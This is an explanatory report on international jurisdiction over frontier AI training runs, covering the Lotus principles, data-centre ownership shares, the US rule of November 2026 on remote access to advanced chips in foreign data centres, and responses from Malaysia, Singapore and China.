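# Who may regulate frontier AI training: disputes over location and jurisdiction

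## What a training run is and on what grounds a state may regulate it

A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets the parameters of an AI model from data. The parameters are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A run that aims at a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, can concern several governments at once. The developer may have its headquarters in one country and rent a data centre in a second. The chips may fall under the export law of a third, and the users may live in a fourth. No treaty assigns such a run to one of these countries. Governments that want to regulate it rely on general principles of international law, most of them older than the computer, about when a state may apply its rules to conduct with a foreign element. (International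 lawyers call every country a state; California and Texas are US states, members of a federation.)

### What a run needs and why it can be far away

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose language model. The developer takes a large body of text, hides words in it at random and has the model fill the gaps. Each wrong guess leads to a small correction of the model's parameters, and after enough corrections the model can handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Fine-tuning and other later steps modify a model that already works, and a second company can carry them out without knowing how the first one built it. One product can therefore result from computations in two countries, so "the place of training" can be ambiguous.

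Training the base model takes an enormous amount of compute, or calculation. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Fist and colleagues, already described data centres with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic. The accelerators exchange intermediate results throughout the run, so developers usually want them on one site with enough electricity and cooling for all of them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* puts the cost of frontier AI at billions of dollars in compute, data and engineering talent. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that existing rules, including the EU AI Act, assume a long, expensive and geographically concentrated computation by a developer who owns or rents the machines. Ansari adds that models now gain part of their capability from compute used after training, while they answer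 queries, which rules about training runs do not cover.

Only the building, the chips and the power supply for a training run have to be in the same place. Training data and code travel over a network, and engineers can start, watch and correct a run from another continent. A delay of a fraction of a second between developer and data centre does no harm, because nobody is waiting for an answer while the model trains. Once the run is over, the developer can copy the parameters to servers near the users.

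A developer also may not own the data centre it uses. Heim and colleagues explain that a data centre of this size costs so much to build that developers often rent capacity from a cloud company, though some run their own sites. A developer may choose a foreign site for cheaper power, faster permits, or access to chips that it cannot import at home (the situation that the United States' rule on remote access addresses). It may also want lighter regulation, and Heim and colleagues warn that oversight in a few countries might push AI work into less strict ones.

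### Five positions a state can hold

The host state is the one where the data centre is located. Its authorities grant the building permit and the grid connection, and its police can enter the building.

A home state is where a company involved in the run, or its ultimate parent, has its seat. The company always has to be named, since the developer and the data centre operator often come from different countries. The supplier state is the one whose export law governs the chips, wherever a customer installs them. A market state is one where people can use or buy the finished model, and the European Union acts as one for its members. An affected state suffers harm from a run or test that took place elsewhere, and it may have no business connection with the run.

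A state can occupy several of these positions at once, as the United States frequently does. Malaysia may be only the host.

### The powers to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce

Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people and events, into three powers. A state prescribes when it makes a rule, such as a duty to report any training run above a certain size. It adjudicates when its courts judge whether someone broke the rule. It enforces when its officials compel obedience, for example by searching a building, seizing servers or cutting the power. A state can have the power to prescribe without the power to enforce, and this can easily happen when a training run crosses borders.

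The classic authority on that gap is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish steamer *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, outside the waters of any state, and eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer of the watch, Demons. France argued that only French courts had jurisdiction over him, according to the text of the judgment at WorldCourts. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey on 7 September 1927.

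Two propositions in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* still frame the subject. The first is that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless a permissive rule allows it. The second is that this does not by itself bar a state from applying its own law, in its own courts, to things done abroad, and that states keep "a wide measure of discretion" in doing so. A state may therefore be free to legislate about an AI training run in another country, but its inspectors may not enter the data centre unless the host state consents.

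The *Lotus* judgment is weaker authority than its fame suggests. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* notes that the judges split six to six and that the President's casting vote settled the matter. Moore dissented only over one article of the Turkish penal code; he did not dispute that international law left Turkey free to prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, attacked the reasoning itself, objecting to the idea that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established custom". Lawyers still know the case chiefly for that idea, and Kentaro Wani (2026), in a Japanese re-examination of the judgment, returns to the text to ask what the court decided about it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea later ruled out prosecutions like Turkey's by allowing only the flag state or the accused's own state to bring penal proceedings after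 such a collision, but the ban on acting in foreign territory has lasted.

### Four grounds for making a rule

In practice, governments usually base a claim of jurisdiction on a recognised link between themselves and the conduct, and seldom rely only on the absence of a prohibition. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes the links that apply to data centres from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers.

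Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil. This is the host state's basis for jurisdiction, and the one governments invoke most often for data centres. The effects principle covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial consequences on the state's territory. Richardson and colleagues treat effects as a branch of territoriality, but separating the two is useful here because a host state and a market state can both call their claims "territorial" when those claims are based on events thousands of kilometres apart. "Substantial" is hard to define. Anyone with an internet connection may be able to reach a new model, and if availability alone were enough, every country would have a claim over every training run.

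The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The US CLOUD Act, for example, compels American providers to disclose data they control regardless of where they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work at home and abroad, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* sets out. But international law traditionally determines a company's nationality by its place of incorporation, so a home state's claim to regulate a developer is more contestable when the developer trains through a foreign subsidiary than when it signs the contract itself.

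The protective principle lets a state regulate conduct abroad, including by foreigners, that threatens its security. Richardson and colleagues cite it, along with nationality, as a basis for data-access laws like those of the United States and China. None of the four principles attaches to an object, and a chip does not carry its maker's nationality. A supplier state that wants to control how chips are used after export must therefore base its claim on the exporter's nationality, the conditions it set when the chips left its territory, or, under the protective principle, its own security.

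These grounds overlap, and general international law does not rank them. A brief on European cloud policy from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) discusses an example from outside AI, *King v. OVH*. Canadian authorities ordered a provider to produce data even though the provider had its headquarters in the EU and held the data there.

Enforcement does not overlap so easily. A state that cannot send officers abroad can still act at home. It may fine the company's local branch, close its market to the company, stop the next shipment of chips, or order a company under its authority to do something in another country. Cloud companies are the obvious ones to receive such an order. Heim and colleagues find that a provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical records whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job has used. The provider can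 also cut the customer off. Without access to the customer's own code and data, it cannot at present check what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Whether a shutdown order respects the *Lotus* rule is open to argument, because the official signs it at home but the machines stop in another state.

### Territory, provider and chip maker

Governments have spent heavily on domestic data centres in the name of "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of it: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms whose accelerators the data centres use. These levels correspond to the host state, the operator's home state and, roughly, the supplier state.

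The Oxford data cover nine public cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, and only 24 countries had equipment suited to training. The United States hosted 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies therefore ran at least 61 regions outside the United States, and non-European companies ran at least 21 of the 27 in the EU. According to the reading of the Oxford data in Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers.

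The census covers only public clouds, omits smaller local providers (an acknowledged limitation), and counts regions without measuring their size. But the gap between hosting and control appears in other measures too. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the most advanced AI* reports that the UK hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of around 0.1 per cent.

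Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far foreign governments could claim jurisdiction over data centres based on the operator's nationality. In 2024 they used a standard query to an AI search tool to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth 360 billion dollars. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, and used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, which most projects do not publish.

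| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

From this they estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's compute. This is the 54 per cent of capacity located in the United States plus 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. For AI data centres, they estimate up to 80 per cent.

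The researchers stress that these numbers are rough. The 54 per cent comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the biggest cloud companies, and the 48 per cent is a share of investment, some of it only promised. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. Where the operator is known, American firms account for about 75 per cent, so the true American share could be well above 48. However, public data on China are sparse, which could make the American share look too high. The figure of about 53 per cent for investment operated by foreign companies also seems to include Chinese companies operating in China, and without them it is nearer 49.

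Even a precise percentage would measure possible claims rather than control. Richardson and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that what a government achieves depends on its means of enforcement, its agreements with other states and the company's cooperation. They expect Washington to have to negotiate with the host countries. The hosts also have practical power, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country was among the most common reasons for delay or cancellation in the data. In Malaysia, 30 per cent of projects had at least one reported setback.

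### One invented run, four countries

Suppose a developer headquartered in Shanghai rents 20,000 American accelerators for three months from a Malaysian company, in a data centre in Johor. Engineers in Shanghai direct the training run, and the developer then offers the finished model to customers in the European Union. Malaysia has in recent years hedged between the United States and China, according to Tech Policy Press, and would probably prefer not to choose between their claims.

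| Authority and position | What it might claim | Ground | What it can do without another state's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, home state of the developer | That the company must follow Chinese law on AI, data and cooperation with the state, in Johor as in Shanghai | Nationality; territorial for the engineers' work in Shanghai | Give orders to the headquarters, question staff in China, fine the company there |
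| Malaysia, host state and home state of the operator | That the run needs its permission and must meet its rules on safety, energy and reporting | Territorial; nationality for the operator | Inspect the site, seize equipment, halt the run |
| United States, supplier state | That a Chinese developer may not use these chips, or only under conditions | Nationality of the exporter, conditions of export, protective | Punish the exporter, refuse further chips, act against assets in the United States |
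| European Union, market state | That the developer must document the training and limit the model's risks before offering it in Europe | Effects; territorial for the sale | Fine the developer's European business, keep the model off the market |

Small changes to the story would alter the table. If the operator in Johor were a subsidiary of an American cloud company, the United States would also be the home state of the operator's parent, and could try to make the parent switch off the machines. If the developer hired a firm in Singapore to fine-tune the model, Singapore would become the host or home state of a later stage of the work. If software being tested during the run broke into a hospital network in Chile, Chile would be an affected state and could base a claim on the effects in its territory, and perhaps on its security, even though no company, chip or customer in the story is Chilean.

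## Chinese developers training in Southeast Asia and the United States' rule on remote access

The hypothetical training run in Johor resembles a real practice. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American accelerators rented them instead from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries. On 19 November 2026, a United States rule restricting such rentals took effect. It binds data centre operators outside the United States, even those with no American owner, so the dispute is about how much authority a supplier state has over a chip once someone else owns it.

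### The 2023 control and the rental market

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced computing chips in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, tightened the restrictions with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A commentary in the National Law Review (2026) highlights the wording that later caused trouble, which restricted exports of these chips even to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau.

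The licence requirement also applies if a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026). The list covers China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries, and American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the control by ordering chips through a Singaporean subsidiary.

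The 2023 text did not expressly address whether chips that a Malaysian company buys, owns and runs in Malaysia are "for" a Chinese company that rents time on them, and older official advice suggested that renting was unrestricted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS as advising that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of American export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

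A rental market developed on that understanding. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, out of proportion to the size of their economies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training new language models in Southeast Asian data centres. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) names both companies, along with Tencent, as the kind of customer that data centres in the region could serve without breaking American law.

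The best-known supplier is Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. That arrangement involves Malaysia as host state, Singapore as home state of the operator's parent, China as home state of the customer and the United States as supplier state. It does not by itself prove that Alibaba trained a model there, since the same chips can be switched between training models and answering users' queries.

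### A worldwide system that BIS never enforced

In its last days the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork. On 15 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. A customer could receive up to roughly 1,700 advanced processors a year without a licence, according to the White House.

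Industry and several American partners and allies protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The new rule took eighteen months to write.

The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement from one section of the regulations to another, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and that exporters still needed licences for chips meant for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The guidance also gave an assurance to bona fide operators of existing data centres, provided that they otherwise complied with the regulations.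 Operators had some reason to think that BIS was concerned with who bought the chips and would not restrict renting them out.

### What the rule of November 2026 requires

BIS announced its replacement on 15 November 2026 and filed the text for public inspection the next day. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the rule effective on publication, 19 November. Data centres that already had Chinese customers get a 90-day grace period. Press reports disagree about the rule's start date, and Garekar puts it at the end of those 90 days.

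The rule's core provision, a new § 744.24, controls the use of chips in data centres. A person needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give covered companies more than a set amount of computing power. A covered company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre may be anywhere outside the United States.

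BIS measures the amount in total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip this is twice the peak number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip released in 2022, reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The rule adds up the chips and applies above 12,000,000:

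12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can give covered companies access to at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, according to the National Law Review's estimates.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
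| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia rack with 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for a rule about frontier AI. If the 20,000 accelerators in the hypothetical run were H100s, they would total about 317 million TPP, more than 26 times the limit. The threshold also applies to computing capacity whether or not it is used for training. An operator that gives a Chinese company 800 H100s to answer customers' questions needs a licence, as it would if the company used them to train a model. BIS intends this, since it refers to both training and running advanced models. It exempts only systems that just rank or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendation tool, and a supplier that relies on the exemption must report the arrangement.

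The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. Suppose an operator gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site has about 6.3 million TPP, which would not require a licence on its own, but if the sites are linked, their combined 12.7 million does. Morrison Foerster's lawyers suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest.

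The customer test also covers a customer with no Chinese connection of its own if it trains or supplies models for a user in China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The chip seller has to find this out, and BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on direct or indirect ownership. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the matter before going ahead.

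The control also continues after the sale. If an operator bought chips for a permitted purpose and later takes on a large Chinese tenant, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This applies regardless of who imported the chips. From 19 November, sellers that export without a licence must also warn the buyer that such a change needs American permission.

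A separate rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. BIS can add countries, and when it reviews an application it considers how well the country's export controls work and how closely its authorities cooperate with BIS, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence if the supplier files monthly reports.

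American companies do not have the same exclusion from § 744.24. Amazon could bring 5,000 H100s into Johor without a licence, as long as its supplier sent the reports, but would need a licence before renting 800 of them to Alibaba. BIS reviews such applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to shipping most of these chips to China itself.

Operators that already gave covered companies "significant" computing power before the rule was published have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though lawyers assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The stated sanction, losing future chips, may matter more to a growing data centre than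 a fine from a foreign court.

### Did the 2023 control already cover rented chips?

BIS presents the rule as an extension of existing law, but also claims that some renting was already illegal. BIS says the 2023 control already applied if a covered company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's total computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

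The two tests can produce opposite results. If a Chinese customer rents 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it has 10 per cent of the capacity, so the older control does not apply even as BIS reads it. But those 1,000 chips provide 15.8 million TPP, which triggers the new control. If one Chinese company rents all 600 H100s in a small data centre, the chips provide only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but the data centre may have needed a licence since 2023 under BIS's reading of the older control.

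A narrow version of this claim is defensible. If a company in Singapore buys 5,000 chips because Alibaba has promised to rent them all, it is natural to say the chips are "for" Alibaba, and a rule based only on who owns them would be very easy to evade. The 50 per cent test limits the claim to roughly this kind of tenant.

BIS's own statements and actions are evidence against this. It had advised that computing services were outside the regulations. It had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote use of controlled technology, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and doubts whether the existing one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, supports every part of the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about past arrangements "contestable", and the National Law Review's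 commentary treats them as a retroactive ban. Garekar also reports that serving Chinese companies in this way was not illegal before the rule.

The doubt is strongest for an operator that bought chips for general use and later found that one Chinese tenant had come to use more than half of its capacity. In 2024, the operator could not have known from the words "for an entity" that a percentage mattered. If a Chinese company arranged the purchase from the beginning, BIS has the stronger argument, and the outcome would depend on contracts and messages that show whom the buyer intended the chips for.

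### The American claim under the principles of jurisdiction

WilmerHale's doubts concern American law. The rule raises a separate problem under international law, because it applies to contracts such as one between a Malaysian operator and a Chinese customer for work done in Malaysia.

The first sale is the easiest part to justify, because Nvidia is an American company and the United States may regulate its exports on the basis of nationality. Territory provides less support, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced accelerators and a chip can reach Johor without ever having been in the United States. American law covers such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects certain foreign-made goods to American export law because they derive from American technology or software. BIS kept the worldwide version of that rule for advanced chips. But the United States' claim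 to regulate these goods still needs support from one of the four grounds of jurisdiction.

The American seller is no longer involved when the operator rents out the chip. Arguably, the operator accepted the American conditions when it bought the hardware. The new duty to warn buyers strengthens that argument for chips sold since 19 November, but does little to strengthen it for chips already installed by then, whose owners may have relied on the earlier advice about computing services.

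BIS mostly argues from security. It says that rented computing power could help to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. This fits the protective principle, but the rule is broad. A Chinese company that trains a translation model on 800 chips needs a licence on the same terms as one that works for the military, and any harm to the United States would depend on what somebody later did with the model. Jurisdiction based on effects in the United States is equally indirect for the same reason.

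A gap in the rule makes the security argument look even weaker. According to the National Law Review's commentary, § 744.24 does not apply to data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there have not left the country. As far as this rule is concerned, a Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Texas that it may not rent in Johor. An American official could answer that the government can use ordinary domestic powers to inspect a site in Texas, demand its records and seize its machines, but can rely only on export law in Johor.

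Enforcement of the rule stays within the limit set by the *Lotus* judgment, because American inspectors do not enter Malaysian buildings. Instead, the seller asks for the customer records and withholds the chips if it does not receive them. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. For governments that "tolerate evasion", BIS mentions import restrictions and a lower status in the American licensing system. The United States would take each of these steps under its own law, but they can induce a host state to use its own police and regulators for enforcement, as began to happen in Malaysia within days.

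### Singapore and Malaysia respond

Singapore's ministries for digital development and for trade responded within hours. In a joint statement, they said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with the American authorities. They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws, including export controls, but they promised action only against those who "flout our laws". Singapore's position accepts that the United States can set conditions on American exports, but reserves enforcement on Singapore's territory for Singapore's own laws.

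The investigations are divided in the same way, with authorities in Singapore and the United States examining Megaspeed and other companies in parallel, each for breaches of its own law. One Singaporean inquiry concerns possible false declarations over the purchase of servers, an offence that does not depend on whether American export rules apply in Singapore. It also involves Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office there. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, Garekar reports. Singapore depends on that help to obtain evidence held in the United States. The United States had the same difficulty obtaining information from abroad when it wanted to know who used its chips in Johor.

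Singapore also has a commercial grievance. The five-country licence leaves American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft largely free to bring in chips, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. The competitor needs that licence to expand even if it has no Chinese customers, which is odd for a rule about Chinese customers. The ministries' talk of "trusted access for Singapore companies" addresses this disadvantage.

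Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that data centre operators should comply with it, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once the requirements were clear, and to ask Washington how they applied to services for third parties. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had traded or re-exported chips in breach of American rules, and wanted to see shipping documents before it accused anyone. Malaysian authorities were meanwhile investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, which denies that it helped to circumvent export controls.

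Johari's ministry could not have named the Chinese customers, because operators had never had to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan says that some operators provide only the building, power and cooling and may not know who uses the machines inside. This makes the rule harder to apply, because it depends on what operators know.

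Malaysia intends to collect the information by law. Johari had said on 12 November, before the American rule appeared, that data centres would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of processors they import. He later said the duty would apply only to processors subject to American export controls. The planned law would rest on Malaysia's territorial jurisdiction, and Malaysian officials would enforce it, but BIS in Washington would decide which processors it covers, through a list that BIS writes. The government expects to put a bill on data centres before parliament in 2027, after the American grace period ends.

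The United States did not wait for it and had blacklisted several companies in the region by 24 November, including three it described as Malaysian. Malaysia replied that only two of the three were Malaysian. It did not contest the listing, and it prepared an advisory telling data centre operators not to host the blacklisted firms, lease them space or provide them with services. The American listing by itself restricted only what the firms could obtain from suppliers, whereas the advisory, as an act of the host state, could also deprive them of data centre space.

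Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that "We will comply", while his colleagues continued to discuss the rule with Washington. He played down the damage, arguing in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that mostly Western cloud companies run the largest Malaysian sites and use them for their own needs. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed. That loss is modest for the whole economy, but data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The government has so much invested in American chips that it has little reason to contest the rule's legal basis,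 so its compliance is poor evidence that it accepts that basis as valid.

The rule was still in force at the start of December, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) was advising companies to prepare for enforcement inquiries.

### China's objection

The Chinese government objected through two ministries on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" comes from American court procedure, where it means a court's power over a defendant from outside its territory, but Chinese officials use it for American rules that reach conduct in other countries. Guo also accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

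China's Commerce Ministry asked for consultation and said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also complained that the rule departed from a consensus between the two countries' leaders.

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is strong against § 744.24, because the rule governs what a Malaysian operator may sell to a Chinese customer in Malaysia. It is weaker against the five-country licence, because states commonly decide which goods may be exported to which destinations, and refusing to supply goods does not in itself command anyone abroad to do anything. Beijing's statements did not distinguish between the two measures.

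Beijing also did not claim that Chinese law should govern the computation in Johor. It could have based such a claim on the nationality of Alibaba or ByteDance, but it spoke instead of the "legitimate rights and interests" of Chinese companies, the language a state uses to protect its nationals against another government. China's interest here coincides with a strong reading of the host state's territorial rights, since Malaysia allowed the renting when left to itself. But Malaysia chose to comply, and China has no legal power to make a Malaysian operator keep a Chinese tenant.

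Some of the Chinese criticism concerned how the rule was made. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, called it hasty and blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. The American record partly supports him. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. ("Super Intelligence" has been the official American term for artificial intelligence since an executive order of 2026.) Divided authorship does not affect the rule's standing in international law, but it may affect how long the rule lasts.

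### Manus and the nationality of a developer

China has also asserted authority over a company in Singapore. The company, Manus, develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its founders built the business in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment.

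This dispute concerned a company's nationality and the control of its technology, not a training run, so it does not determine who may regulate a data centre. Under the usual test, a company incorporated in Singapore is Singaporean, whoever founded it. China's better argument is territorial. If engineers developed the technology in China, China may regulate its transfer abroad, just as the United States may attach conditions to an American company's exports. The founders' nationality gives China authority over them as individuals, but not automatically over a foreign company they run.

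A developer that moves its headquarters to Singapore, as Manus did, and has no Chinese parent no longer meets the headquarters test of the American rule, § 744.24, even if the same engineers rent the same chips. BIS requires checks on Chinese ownership and control to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

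## American companies building data centres in Abu Dhabi and Finland

In the dispute over Johor, the United States was the supplier state and had to act through chip sellers. When an American company builds or runs a data centre abroad, the United States is also the company's home state and can give it orders directly. The United States has taken opposite positions on two such projects. In May 2025 it sponsored a campus in Abu Dhabi for American companies. In September 2026 President Trump objected to Google's plan to build a data centre in Finland, and two months later he threatened to tax American companies that build them abroad.

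### The campus and its chips

Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. Its planned size is 5 gigawatts, and the US Commerce Department called it the largest data centre deployment outside the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies* (2026). For comparison, Finland's five nuclear reactors have a combined capacity of about 4.4 gigawatts, according to ChannelNews' *Enquête pénale en cours contre Google en Finlande*.

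The best-known part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the president's brother, builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The UAE is therefore the host state and the builder's home state, while the United States is the supplier state and the home state of both operators. Public accounts are less clear about who owns the accelerators.

They also don't establish that OpenAI will train a frontier model there. The Commerce Department promoted the campus as a place from which American cloud companies could quickly serve the nearly half of the world's population living within about 2,000 miles. That suggests the accelerators would be used to answer users' questions, though they could also train models.

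The United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE since October 2023, so the campus depends on continued American permission. According to a 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq, the May 2025 chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia followed years of security concerns about exports to the region. The deals came with strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users.

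Under the terms the two governments made public, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to the American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the chips. The campus would check its customers' identities and reserve its computing power for American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in Abu Dhabi, which helps explain why an administration that wanted data centres at home supported this one abroad. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, again on security and reporting conditions.

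The detailed conditions remain confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether American officials may inspect the site, how often G42 must report, or whether any of the conditions differ between training and answering queries.

According to Mondaq's advisory, the maximum civil penalty for breaching the export rules is about 370,000 dollars per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties can include fines of up to a million dollars and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The rules can also apply to a company with no American owner, for example if it knowingly buys chips that somebody else exported without a licence. The rule on remote access added a further limit in November 2026.

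### What Microsoft and G42 promised in 2024

Microsoft and G42 had earlier attempted something similar by contract. In April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. To reassure the American and Emirati governments, the two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is an agreement between the companies, which they drew up in close consultation with both governments.

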